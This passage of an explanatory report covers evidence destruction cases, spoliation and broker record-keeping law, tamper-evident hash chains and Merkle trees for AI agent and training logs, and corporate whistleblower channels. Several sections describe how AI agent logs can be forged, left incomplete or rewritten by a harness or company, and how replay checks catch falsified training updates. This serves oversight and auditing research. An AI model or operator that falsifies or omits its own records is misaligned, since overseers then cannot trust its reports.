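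The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction on 31 May 2005 because the judge had misinstructed the jury. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* explains that the offence required consciousness of wrongdoing and a particular official proceeding in mind, and that intending only to "impede" was not enough. The judge had told the jury it could convict even if Andersen sincerely believed it was acting lawfully. The justices also said that, in ordinary circumstances, managers do nothing wrong by telling staff to follow a valid retention policy, but they did not decide whether these circumstances were ordinary. A properly instructed jury might still have convicted, but prosecutors dropped the case later that year. The ruling came too late to save the firm, which had stopped auditing public companies in 2002.

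Congress had not waited for the appeal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 created three relevant offences.

- Section 1519 of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation. The investigation need not have started, since the section also covers acts done "in contemplation" of one. The maximum sentence is 20 years.
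- Section 1512(c) punishes anyone who corruptly destroys a document to keep it out of an official proceeding, also with up to 20 years. It applies to people who do the shredding themselves.
- Section 1520 requires auditors of public companies to keep their working papers for five years, with up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations. The SEC later set the period at seven years by regulation.

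The first two offences require proof of intent. The audit-paper rule is easier to enforce because an auditor who shreds the papers in year three has broken it whether or not anyone expected an investigation. However, the auditor can be imprisoned only if the violation was wilful.

### A McKinsey partner and his to-do list

Prosecutors rarely get evidence of intent as clear as they had against Martin Elling, a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey. He had directed the client team on about 30 projects for Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. In one of those projects, in 2013, McKinsey advised Purdue on how to "turbocharge" sales.

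The Justice Department's *Former Senior Partner at McKinsey & Company Sentenced* (2025) describes how the partner left evidence that he had deleted Purdue documents. On 4 July 2018, after reading that state attorneys general were suing a Purdue director, he emailed a colleague to suggest talking with the firm's risk committee about whether to do anything besides "eliminating all our documents and emails". In August he sent himself a to-do list for home that included deleting old Purdue documents from his laptop. Three days later he reminded himself to remove the Purdue folder from the computer's wastebasket. Government analysts could still tell that he had removed a folder with more than 100 items, and could read file names that went back to 2004.

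Elling pleaded guilty in January 2025 to destroying records to obstruct an investigation, the offence that Sarbanes-Oxley created. A judge sentenced him that May to six months in prison and a $40,000 fine. McKinsey had agreed in 2024 to pay $650 million over its work for opioid makers. Elling's messages to himself proved the crime, but no one could reconstruct the contents of the files from their names alone.

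### What a court can do about lost evidence

Most spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep, never becomes a criminal matter. In US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic information, and a judge applies its steps in order.

1. Did the party have a duty to preserve the information because it anticipated litigation or was already in it? If not, the rule provides no remedy.

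2. Did the party lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it? Reasonable steps need not be perfect, as the committee's notes acknowledge in JD Supra's *The Rules of Preservation*. A company that ran a careful hold and then lost a server to a flood has probably done enough.

3. Can the other side get the information elsewhere? Electronic records often exist in several places. If the recipient of a deleted email still has it, the law does not treat it as lost.

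4. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If so, the judge may order whatever is needed to repair the harm and no more, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion or making the party pay legal costs.

5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information? Only then may the judge presume that the lost material was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against the party. These penalties do not require a separate finding of harm.

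Before December 2015, some federal courts let juries assume that lost evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, even if that party had only been negligent. Allman (2020) quotes the view that the new rule's biggest change for electronic evidence was to require "intent to deprive" instead. The rule's drafters worried that companies were keeping too much data for fear of severe penalties. In their note, which e-Discovery Team reproduces, they criticized the "excessive effort and money" spent on preservation.

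That reform makes it hard for the injured party to prove its case. It has to show that it was harmed by losing messages it has never read, and to get the severe penalties it must also show what the other side was thinking. A company that loses messages through carelessness therefore runs a fairly small risk, and one that deletes them deliberately may hope to have it treated as carelessness.

### Google's disappearing chats

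In a September 2008 memo, Google told its staff to think twice before writing about "hot topics" and announced that its internal chat tool would be "off the record" by default. With history off, chats were deleted after 24 hours. When Google expected a lawsuit, it told the staff concerned to keep relevant chats but left the default in place, so each of them had to turn history on for each conversation. *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)* (Edelman, 2025) collects the memo and the later court filings. Edelman is a longstanding critic of the company, but most of the material is quotation.

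When records are kept for only a day, almost any delay in stopping deletion loses everything created before it stops. The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, but Google did not suspend automatic deletion for staff under a legal hold until February 2023, more than two years later.

Some staff treated the setting as a way to avoid leaving evidence. According to the government's filings, one employee under a hold proposed a history-off chat that excluded a colleague because he was also under a hold. Training materials described an off-the-record chat as "better than sending the email". The government also said that the record contained eight times as many substantive chats from two witnesses after automatic deletion stopped, which suggests how much had been deleted before. Google replied that the government had not shown specific intent or harm, or even proved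 that relevant messages were lost.

Three federal judges considered the practice, and only one imposed a penalty.

| Judge and case | Finding on the chats | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| James Donato, Epic Games' case over the Android app store (2023) | Google intentionally failed to preserve relevant evidence | He ordered Google to pay some legal costs and told the jury that it could assume the lost chats were unfavourable; the jury found for Epic |
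| Amit Mehta, the government's case over search (2024) | He was surprised at how hard Google worked to "avoid creating a paper trail" | No sanction; he found Google liable on other evidence |
| Leonie Brinkema, the government's case over advertising technology (2025) | "Systemic disregard of the evidentiary rules" | No sanction "at this juncture"; she found Google liable on most of the claims |

The Mehta quotation comes from Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, and Brinkema's words come from IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google, Judge Finds Search Giant Monopolizes Certain* (2025). Brinkema added that nobody should take her decision as condoning what Google did. Both judges had enough surviving evidence to rule against the company, so a presumption about the missing chats would have changed little. Those chats might have been necessary in a weaker case, and an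 opponent with fewer resources than the US government might never have learned how the setting worked.

At a hearing in August 2024, Brinkema noted that if chats had been saved by default, the government could have seen when someone deleted one and asked why. Elling's deletions stood out because he made them by hand, whereas no single deletion looks suspicious when everything is deleted on a schedule.

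### Fixed periods: the rule for brokers

US securities law sets minimum retention periods for broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. Under the SEC's Rule 17a-4, they must keep ledgers and similar accounts for six years and business communications for three, and the records must be easy to reach for the first two years. The rule also governs how firms store electronic records so that nobody can change them undetected. Because these periods apply whether or not anyone expects a dispute, a regulator who asks for a two-year-old message does not have to prove that the firm should have expected one.

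A firm can keep only what passes through its own systems, and traders and bankers also use their own phones. In December 2021 a J.P. Morgan subsidiary admitted that its staff had for years discussed business by text, WhatsApp and personal email without preserving the messages. Managers responsible for enforcing the record-keeping rules had done the same. During those years the firm often answered SEC subpoenas without searching personal devices, so investigators in other cases received incomplete evidence. The subsidiary paid the SEC $125 million. In September 2022 another 16 firms agreed to pay the SEC a total of more than $1.1 billion, and the futures regulator collected a further $710 million from 11 financial institutions.

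Failing to keep the messages was itself the offence, so the SEC did not have to show that any of the missing ones concealed fraud. That makes the rule much easier to enforce than Rule 37(e), but critics thought it led to penalties out of proportion to any harm.

The SEC had begun to soften its approach by September 2024, when it charged the investment bank Qatalyst Partners but imposed no fine, because the firm had reported itself and fixed the problem. Two commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, then called for a rethink, arguing that even firms that try hard cannot capture every message. In January 2025, a group of 12 firms settled for about $63 million in total, far less than the 2022 group paid. The smaller fines left the retention periods unchanged but made it cheaper to break the rule, especially for firms that reported their own violations.

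### When deletion is legitimate

Companies have good reasons to delete records. When a company is sued, lawyers must search and read what it has kept, which can cost far more than storing it. Old files also contain personal information about staff and customers. European data-protection law forbids keeping such information in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, so saving everything could be illegal. Deleting files also leaves less for hackers to steal. These reasons are especially strong for the logs of AI systems, which may contain users' private conversations.

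Routine deletion and concealment can leave the same records missing, so judges examine the circumstances, of which timing is usually the most revealing. A company can credibly explain the loss of last year's chats if it has deleted chats after 90 days for a decade, but not if it had an accident and then cut the period to a week. Andersen's policy was older than Enron's troubles, but reminders to follow it became more frequent just as the firm came to expect an investigation.

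Selective deletion is also suspicious. An automatic schedule deletes flattering and damaging messages alike, whereas Elling singled out one client. Google's case was harder because the default applied to everyone, but staff who moved sensitive subjects into disappearing chats were choosing what would be deleted. Written statements about the purpose of deletion can be decisive, and Brinkema called Google's 2008 memo an "incredible smoking gun".

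The excuse that a deletion was routine is much weaker if a separate legal duty required the company to keep the record. If the company knew of the duty and normally obeyed it, a court may infer that the one lapse was deliberate, according to *Rule 37(e)*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*. Breaching the duty may also suggest that the company should have foreseen a lawsuit from the people the duty was meant to protect. A broker that loses three months of messages it was required to keep therefore has a weaker excuse than a software company with no such duty.

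## Showing that a record has not been altered

A broker can keep a message for the full three years and still hand over an edited version. Regulators usually get their copy from the company they are investigating, so they need a way to tell whether it matches what staff originally wrote.

### Separate custody, write-once storage and audit trails

The simplest safeguard is to give control of records to someone other than the people they describe. If engineers can add test results to an archive but another department controls it, an engineer who wants to change a bad score needs an accomplice in that department. An access log, which lists who opened or changed each file and when, helps investigators find out who was involved. The log needs protection too, because an administrator who can edit both the log and the archive could change the score and delete the evidence. Separate custody works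 poorly against senior managers, who can give orders to both departments.

US broker-dealers face stricter rules. From 1997, the SEC's Rule 17a-4 required them to keep any electronic records in a write-once format, which nobody can overwrite or erase. In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that a firm may now use a system that allows changes if it keeps a complete audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, and the firm must be able to re-create the original record.

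Many firms had been keeping write-once copies only to satisfy the rule. In the Federal Register (2022), the SEC compared these copies to static snapshots, less accessible than the systems firms used every day. The investment company Fidelity told the SEC that examiners typically did not ask for them and requested data from the ordinary systems instead, so regulators often did not read the best-protected copy.

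An audit trail protects the working records, but someone with enough control over the firm's software might falsify the trail. A write-once disk is harder to tamper with, although someone could still replace the whole disk. The 2022 changes also weakened outside custody, because one of the firm's own executives can now promise regulators access to the records. Previously, the firm had to engage a third party who could download the records and who made that promise.

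The audit trail covers only final records. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains, for example, that a broker's final daily list of trades needs a trail, but the versions that exist during the day do not. Under a similar rule, an AI company would have to protect its final safety report but could overwrite any drafts that showed staff softening the conclusions.

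### How a hash chain works

A hash function converts a digital file of any length into a fixed-size number called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash chain links the entries in a log so that each hash depends on everything before it:

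hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry, H is the hash function and hᵢ is the hash stored with the new record.

Suppose an AI company logs three safety scores of 94, 61 and 88. SHA-256 is impractical to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy hash function. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds 17 times the new score, and takes the remainder after dividing by 997. For the first score, the previous hash is set to zero.

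- h₁: 31 × 0 + 17 × 94 = 1,598, which leaves a remainder of 601.
- h₂: 31 × 601 + 17 × 61 = 19,668, which leaves 725.
- h₃: 31 × 725 + 17 × 88 = 23,971, which leaves 43.

A manager later changes the failing score of 61 to 91.

| Entry | Original score | Original hash | Score after the change | Hash recalculated from the new scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 601 | 94 | 601 |
| 2 | 61 | 725 | 91 | 238 |
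| 3 | 88 | 43 | 88 | 898 |

If the manager changes only the score, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 238 for the second entry but finds 725 stored beside it. If the manager also replaces 725 with 238, the third entry's hash should now be 898, but the log still has 43. To hide the change, the manager must recalculate every later hash.

A forger could defeat the toy function by changing the third entry to 155, which would bring the chain back to 43. With SHA-256, no computer could feasibly find such a substitute.

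### Why an outsider must hold the latest hash

A company that controls the whole log can recalculate all the hashes. The forged log would then contain 94, 91 and 88, with hashes of 601, 238 and 898, and would be consistent. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a hash-chained log for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools) and acknowledges that only an outside copy of the latest hash can expose a complete rewrite. If the company had given a regulator the latest hash, 43, on the day of the third test, it could not later pass off a log ending in 898 as the original.

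The regulator does not have to see the scores. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long and does not reveal the file behind it, so a company can deposit one without giving away trade secrets. An outsider could still work out a short entry, such as a score from 0 to 100, by hashing every possible value and seeing which one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

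*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested how much the outside deposit matters by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, because no later hash depended on it. It never detected a fork, in which an operator shows different versions of the log to different people. The full system, with hashes deposited outside, detected every attack.

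A deposit protects only the entries made before it. If a company deposits a hash once a month, it can rewrite up to a month of entries without being caught. Someone outside the company also has to notice if a deposit is late. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, so that organisations in a dispute would not need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. But they accept that a timestamping service or a public log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. A regulator could instead receive the hashes itself.

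### Checking one record among a million

To check an early entry against the latest hash in a chain, an investigator needs all the entries after it. The company may object to handing over a million records so that the investigator can verify one. A Merkle tree solves this problem by arranging the hashes differently.

Suppose the company has four records, A, B, C and D. It hashes each record, then hashes A's and B's hashes together, and does the same for C's and D's. It hashes those two results together to get a single hash, called the root, and deposits the root with an outsider. To prove later that C is unchanged, the company gives an investigator C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The investigator hashes C, hashes the result together with D's hash, then hashes that together with the combined hash of A and B. If anyone has altered C, the final result will not match the deposited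 root.

Each additional level doubles the number of records the tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records, so a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, is enough to check any one of them. The investigator sees only hashes, not the contents of the other records.

The method is well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea of linking hashes to prove dates to work that the cryptographers Haber and Stornetta published in the early 1990s. *Right to History* (2026) reports that later researchers needed only about 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events. It also reports that Merkle trees now protect billions of the certificates that web browsers use to identify sites.

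### What it costs for AI agents and AI training

Protecting an AI agent's records requires little extra time, storage or money. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 47.6 microseconds to record each event with full protection, compared with 20.3 for plain logging. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event, so a million events would take about half a gigabyte, not counting any full contents stored separately. With a deposit after every 100 events, they projected blockchain fees of about $2.30 per 100,000 events. Their workloads were mostly synthetic, but an agent's actions usually take so much longer than logging them that even a large error in the timings would hardly matter.

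Training is harder to verify because a company could make up a plausible log of a training run that never happened. An outsider has to check some of the computation as well as the log. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer regularly saves the state of the model, builds a Merkle tree from the saved copies and deposits the root. A verifier then picks random segments of the run, repeats them and checks that the results agree, apart from small rounding differences. The trainer can delete the segments the verifier did not pick, which limits the storage needed.

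Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, build a signed hash chain over every update to the model and replay a random 1% of the updates. For a model with about 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. If replay were the only check, a trainer who falsified a single update would go undetected 99% of the time, but one who falsified 300 would go undetected only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Falsifying a handful of updates rarely achieves much, so a low rate of checking can be enough.

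However, Liu and Sharma's fast version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with a disguised checking program running on the trainer's own machines. This may be optimistic for a company with skilled engineers and a strong motive to tamper. They also tested it on models far smaller than those of frontier developers, for whom a 19% increase in training time could be very expensive.

### False entries and missing entries

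A hash shows that a record has not changed since someone hashed it, but the record may have been false from the start. The technician who weighs tablets until one passes can add the passing weight to a hash chain, but the entry will still fail ALCOA's requirement that records be accurate.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed that an AI coding agent's log can have a valid hash chain and still be incomplete or false. The harness, the program that connects the AI model to its tools, normally also writes the log. They made one harness omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14, and the hash chain was valid in all 28.

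Omissions also happen without any intent to deceive. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs with one model. When the model requested several actions at once, for example, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, yet the remaining entries looked complete and orderly.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that hashing cannot show that a log is complete. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent, and its log contains two approved emails. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and not logged it. The log, its signatures and any deposited hashes would be identical in both cases, so an auditor who sees nothing else cannot confirm the claim. An auditor can disprove it more easily, by finding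 one sent email that is missing from a complete list of approvals.

The auditor needs a record kept by a second system, such as the mail server that every outgoing email must pass through. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between model and harness and compared it with the harness's own record. The comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. When three people read each record without the ledger, their majority verdict identified only 37% of the altered ones. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

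At an AI company, keeping a second record on another team's server can expose an engineer who hides a failed test, but the second record may not be independent enough, because senior managers may control both teams. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses security features in AI chips, and separate devices attached to them, that could record how a company uses its computing power. Many of these tools do not exist yet or still need stress-testing. The paper also recommends whistleblower programmes, which need no new technology.

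### Theranos: a database that nobody could open

An intact record is also useless if nobody can read it. Sometimes a company has a good reason to make records unreadable, such as deleting personal data. The system in *aiAuthZ* allows this without breaking the chain by erasing the contents of old entries but keeping their hashes. An investigator can still confirm what decision the system logged, but can no longer read the details. At Theranos, a blood-testing company, the contents of records were lost while prosecutors were asking for them.

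Theranos kept all its patients' test results in a custom-built database. According to the law firm Sidley, prosecutors demanded a copy in June 2018, along with the software needed to search it. The next day, one of the company's outside lawyers proposed handing over the database to "let them figure it out". When an employee later warned that a copy alone might not be enough, an in-house lawyer replied that it was not Theranos's problem if the database was "inconvenient for outsiders".

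eDiscovery Today's *Motion to Suppress Evidence Denied for Theranos Defendant* (2021) gives the dates. The company delivered an encrypted copy on 27 August. Its lawyers supplied a password but did not mention that opening the database also required a private key, which Theranos had been unable to obtain. On 29 August it began dismantling the servers that held the original, and by 31 August it had left the building. Staff knew that the system might be impossible to rebuild, because taking it apart would destroy the key. Prosecutors spent September and October trying to open their copy. They did not learn until March 2019 that the original was gone, and not until late 2020 that nobody had the key.

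Holmes then asked the court to exclude customer complaints, test results and a government inspection report, arguing that prosecutors had failed to preserve the database that might have rebutted them. Judge Edward Davila refused in August 2021. He called the claim that the data would have helped her speculative, and noted that only Theranos had ever held a working version. He also rejected the idea that prosecutors should have discovered the problem in the four days before the original disappeared. Prosecutors won fraud convictions without the database, and the appeals court upheld them in *United States of America v. Elizabeth A. Holmes*, an opinion by Judge Nguyen (2025).

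A hash would not have helped, because the encrypted copy could have matched the original bit for bit and still been unreadable. To discover this, prosecutors would have needed to open the copy and run a few searches before Theranos dismantled anything. The SEC's rule for brokers addresses part of this problem by requiring firms to be able to produce electronic records in human-readable form and in a reasonably usable electronic format, as FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025) sets out. An AI company's logs may also depend on encryption keys and in-house software, so a duty to preserve the logs should cover the keys and software too.

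## Reporting channels inside the company

Staff who know which logs matter often report a problem first through an internal channel, such as a hotline, an ethics office or a board committee.

### One report from intake to the board

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example tells a manager about the failed safety test, and the manager decides to release the model in two weeks anyway. The engineer then fills in a form on the company's ethics website, giving the test's name and date and the location of the log.

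The company should give each report a case number and a date at intake. Channels often fail at this stage for mundane reasons. Soltes, in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, made four different inquiries about alleged misconduct to nearly 250 firms, and at one firm in five met an obstacle such as a disconnected phone line, a bounced email or a link to the wrong website. A concern raised in conversation may never enter the system.

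The engineer should then get an acknowledgement from a person who has read the report and can say when to expect news. A reply after three weeks would be useless, because the model would already be on sale. Most firms in Soltes's test answered promptly, which is evidence that companies don't routinely ignore allegations. In the published version, *Paper Versus Practice*, about 10% did not respond in time. But a prompt answer doesn't show that anyone investigated.

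Protecting the engineer's identity is difficult. In a confidential system, a few people know who made the report and must not reveal it, while in an anonymous one, nobody is told, and the engineer answers questions through a mailbox tied to the case number. But leaving out the name gives little protection if only three people ran the test, and the manager who heard the original complaint will know who made the report. An investigator can help hide the source by requesting every safety result from the past month instead of only the one in dispute. Soltes found that firms with signs of weak internal controls and recent penalties from regulators were more likely to discourage anonymity.

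Someone then triages the report, deciding how urgent it is and who should investigate it. That person should be outside the engineer's chain of command. Sorting reports by department could send this one to the manager who approved the release. If the complaint concerns the chief executive, it should go to directors who don't work for the company.

The investigator should secure the evidence before interviewing anyone, because people who are interviewed learn that there is something to delete. In this case, that means copying the test log and stopping the 90-day deletion of the team's chats. The investigation needs someone who can read the log and rerun the test. It can go wrong if the investigator lacks that skill, is told to examine only a narrow question, or spends more time on the engineer's motives than on the model.

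Someone then has to decide whether to delay the release, and should write down the reasons. An investigator who can only send a recommendation to the head of the product has little power, because that person probably wants to launch on time.

When an engineer reports a problem with a model, the company should tell them what it decided. Otherwise, the engineer can't tell whether the team fixed the model or nobody read the report, and may give up or go to an outsider over a problem that no longer exists.

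The board needs a regular summary of the number of reports, how long they took to resolve, how many proved correct and how many reporters later complained of retaliation. Averages can hide a serious case, so directors should also see the gravest reports in full. They should be wary of a low total, because a company can achieve one by not telling staff that the channel exists. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, two accounting professors who studied internal reporting systems, wrote in a 2018 article for NAVEX Global, a company that runs hotlines, that many executive teams had told compliance officers they were aiming for zero reports.

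### Sherron Watkins's memo and the audit committee rule

A report can reach a company's chief executive and still fail. In August 2001, days after Enron's chief executive resigned, Sherron Watkins, a senior accountant, warned his successor, Kenneth Lay, that the company could "implode in a wave of accounting scandals", as the Supreme Court recounted in the Arthur Andersen case.

Lay gave the review to Vinson & Elkins, Enron's main outside law firm, although Watkins had objected that the firm had worked on some of the deals she was questioning. The lawyers did not re-examine the accounting that Andersen had approved, which was her main complaint. In October they advised that Enron did not need a wider investigation, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. In response to her memo, one of the firm's lawyers had also advised Enron on the legal risks of firing her, while the company was still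 supposed to be checking whether she was right. Enron kept her on.

Watkins also warned partners at Andersen. They were more independent of Lay than his lawyers were, but they had approved the accounts and had their own reasons to hope she was wrong.

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes the audit committees of companies listed on US stock exchanges responsible for handling complaints about accounting and auditing. Each committee, a group of independent directors who oversee the accounts, must set up procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with these complaints. Employees must be able to submit such concerns confidentially and anonymously. The committee can also hire its own lawyers at the company's expense, so it need not rely on a firm the chief executive has chosen.

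Under this duty, a listed AI company would have to accept an anonymous complaint about its revenue figures, but not one about a failed safety test unless the failure also raised an accounting question. The section does not set a deadline for an answer or require the committee to tell the employee what it found.

Some companies have also failed to meet its requirements. According to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*, 244 SEC-registered companies have reported since 2008 that a missing or inadequate hotline or whistleblower policy was a material weakness, meaning a flaw serious enough to let a major error into the accounts. Companies identify these weaknesses themselves, and Soltes's results suggest that many more have faulty hotlines, although a bounced email would not always count as a material weakness.

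### Wells Fargo's ethics line

The bank Wells Fargo had most of the formal safeguards a company needs, but its employees still opened millions of accounts without customers' knowledge. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Wells Fargo Cross-Selling Scandal* (2019) lists an ethics programme, a whistleblower hotline to senior management, and a handbook that expressly forbade opening extra accounts to earn bonuses. The bank paid $185 million in fines and dismissed about 5,300 people, most of them junior.

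In September 2016 Wells Fargo's chief executive, John Stumpf, told senators that the bank encouraged all staff to call its ethics line. Several former employees then said that the bank had fired them after they called it, according to The Week's *Ex-Wells Fargo employees say they faced retaliation after calling confidential ethics hotline*. One worker, Ashley, told NPR (2016) that towards the end of her time at the bank she was calling the ethics line or the personnel department about every other day. Another, Bruns, said that the bank dismissed him two months after he complained to the hotline about colleagues' sales practices. Financial Advisor's *Wells Fargo's Stars Thrived While 5,000 Workers Got Fired* also reported the bank's reply that its policies prohibited retaliation and that it was reviewing the whole hotline process.

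These accounts do not prove that the calls caused the dismissals. A bank that fires thousands of people over sales practices will fire some who had called the hotline, even if nobody involved knows about the calls. To find out, an investigator would need to compare the callers with colleagues who had similar jobs and sales records but never called. The bank had the records for this comparison, but the callers did not.

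Dismissal also made it harder for people to find another job. Banks have to report certain dismissals to a national database on a form called a U5, and Ashley told NPR that no other major bank would hire her. The employer writes the entry, so a caller it dismisses unfairly may have to explain the employer's version to every future interviewer.

Wells Fargo's independent directors eventually commissioned their own inquiry. Their lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents, according to the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). If Ashley's account is right, she had been reporting the same conduct to the bank by phone before it fired her.

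### Boeing's Speak Up

In 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing launched Speak Up, an online portal where staff can report concerns about safety, quality or ethics in confidence. Congress later ordered an outside review of the company's safety culture. Over a year, an expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, analysed seven staff surveys and conducted over 250 interviews with people at Boeing and the FAA.

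The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, published in February 2024, describes a Boeing reporting channel, Speak Up, that many staff avoided. Employees didn't know which of several reporting systems to use, and some doubted that Speak Up was anonymous. Managers who set people's pay and promotions could also be assigned to investigate safety reports, including those from their own part of the company. Boeing did not consistently tell employees what had happened to their reports.

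Most employees preferred to report problems to their manager. That can be the quickest way to fix a loose part, but the panel could not confirm that anyone logged these conversations or followed them up systematically. If a manager ignores a spoken warning, the company has no record of it, and directors who look only at the portal's figures will not know that the figures omit it.

The panel's evidence was mostly qualitative, so it cannot show what share of reports went wrong. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded.

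A complaint at Boeing's 737 factory illustrates the problem of managers investigating themselves. Sam Mohawk, a quality investigator there, alleges that in August 2023 a senior manager ordered staff to delete records of defective parts. He filed a Speak Up report about the order. He says months passed with no apparent action and the report then went to the same group of managers he had complained about, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (2024). If so, those managers learned of the accusation while they still controlled the records.

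The FAA announced in *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations. Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) says that the company no longer assigns a Speak Up report to the reporter's direct manager, and that reporters can now follow progress on a private page. The first change is narrower than the panel's call for a sufficiently autonomous investigation process, because a more senior manager in the same chain could still receive the report.

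Reports to Boeing's Speak Up channel rose by 220% from 2023 to 2024, and Boeing says they had nearly quadrupled by 2025. The company takes this as a sign of growing trust, and it might be. But after the door plug accident, Boeing also trained nearly 160,000 employees to identify and report hazards. The accident and the training could both have raised the number of reports without making anyone less afraid to report.

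A survey of the Boeing staff who carry out checks on the FAA's behalf is more informative because it included direct questions about pressure. The share of respondents who said they had experienced interference in the previous 12 months fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 8.9% in 2024. An outside company ran the survey with FAA oversight, but about a third of those invited in 2024 did not answer.

In a recent lawsuit, a senior pilot makes an allegation much like Mohawk's. He claims that Boeing's personnel department forwarded his confidential complaint to the manager he had complained about, and that Boeing fired him weeks later (Romero, 2026, *Boeing fires senior pilot weeks after he reports manager to HR*). As of that report, no court had tested the claim.

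Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, told a conference in November that a company relying only on dashboards and reports can lose touch, because difficult information usually surfaces first on the factory floor. He added that people keep coming forward if they feel heard, respected and "also protected, and I emphasize protected" (Reuters, *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information*, 2026).

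### NASA as a go-between

The expert panel also recommended extending a confidential, non-punitive reporting scheme that Boeing, a union and the FAA already ran in Washington state. US aviation has had a larger scheme of this kind since the 1970s, which separates the person reporting more fully from both the employer and the regulator.

Pilots who make a mistake have good reason to hide it, because the FAA, the US aviation regulator, can fine them or suspend their licences. But other pilots might avoid the same mistake if they heard about it. According to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, an investigation into a 1974 airline crash revealed that people in aviation were not sharing such information, and the FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to someone else, and that August it agreed that NASA, which cannot punish pilots,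 would receive the reports. NASA calls its part the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how NASA removes identifying details from safety reports. Every report has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA staff can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. They then stamp it with the date and return it to the reporter without keeping a copy. They also delete anything else that might identify the reporter or other people named in the report. NASA tells the FAA about urgent hazards after removing these details, and it publishes its wider findings. The FAA states that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

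The returned strip also proves that the pilot filed a report, which matters if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way. Suppose a pilot drifts off an assigned altitude on 1 June and an air traffic controller reports it. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
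- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, without removing the names. The FAA may use these reports for enforcement, but has promised not to use any others that way.

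The design suits honest mistakes, and NASA's independence means that no manager sees the original report, which solves a problem Boeing's staff complained of. It works less well against deliberate misconduct by a company. Once NASA has returned the strip, nobody can contact the witness again, and an account without names proves little against anyone. The FAA's promise also binds only the FAA, so an employer who recognises the story might still punish the person who told it.

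An AI version would also have more trouble keeping reporters anonymous. Thousands of pilots might have drifted off altitude in a given month, so any of them could have written a report with the names removed. But only a few companies train frontier models, and perhaps a dozen people at one of them know about a particular failed test. To protect the engineer who reported it, a neutral body might have to remove so much detail that the regulator could no longer tell what had gone wrong.

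### Do companies with more reports have fewer problems?

Stubben and Welch obtained data from NAVEX Global on the internal reporting systems of more than 900 public companies. They could not see names or the text of the reports. They took three measures of how actively each company used its system, including the number of reports from employees, and compared them with later lawsuits and settlements.

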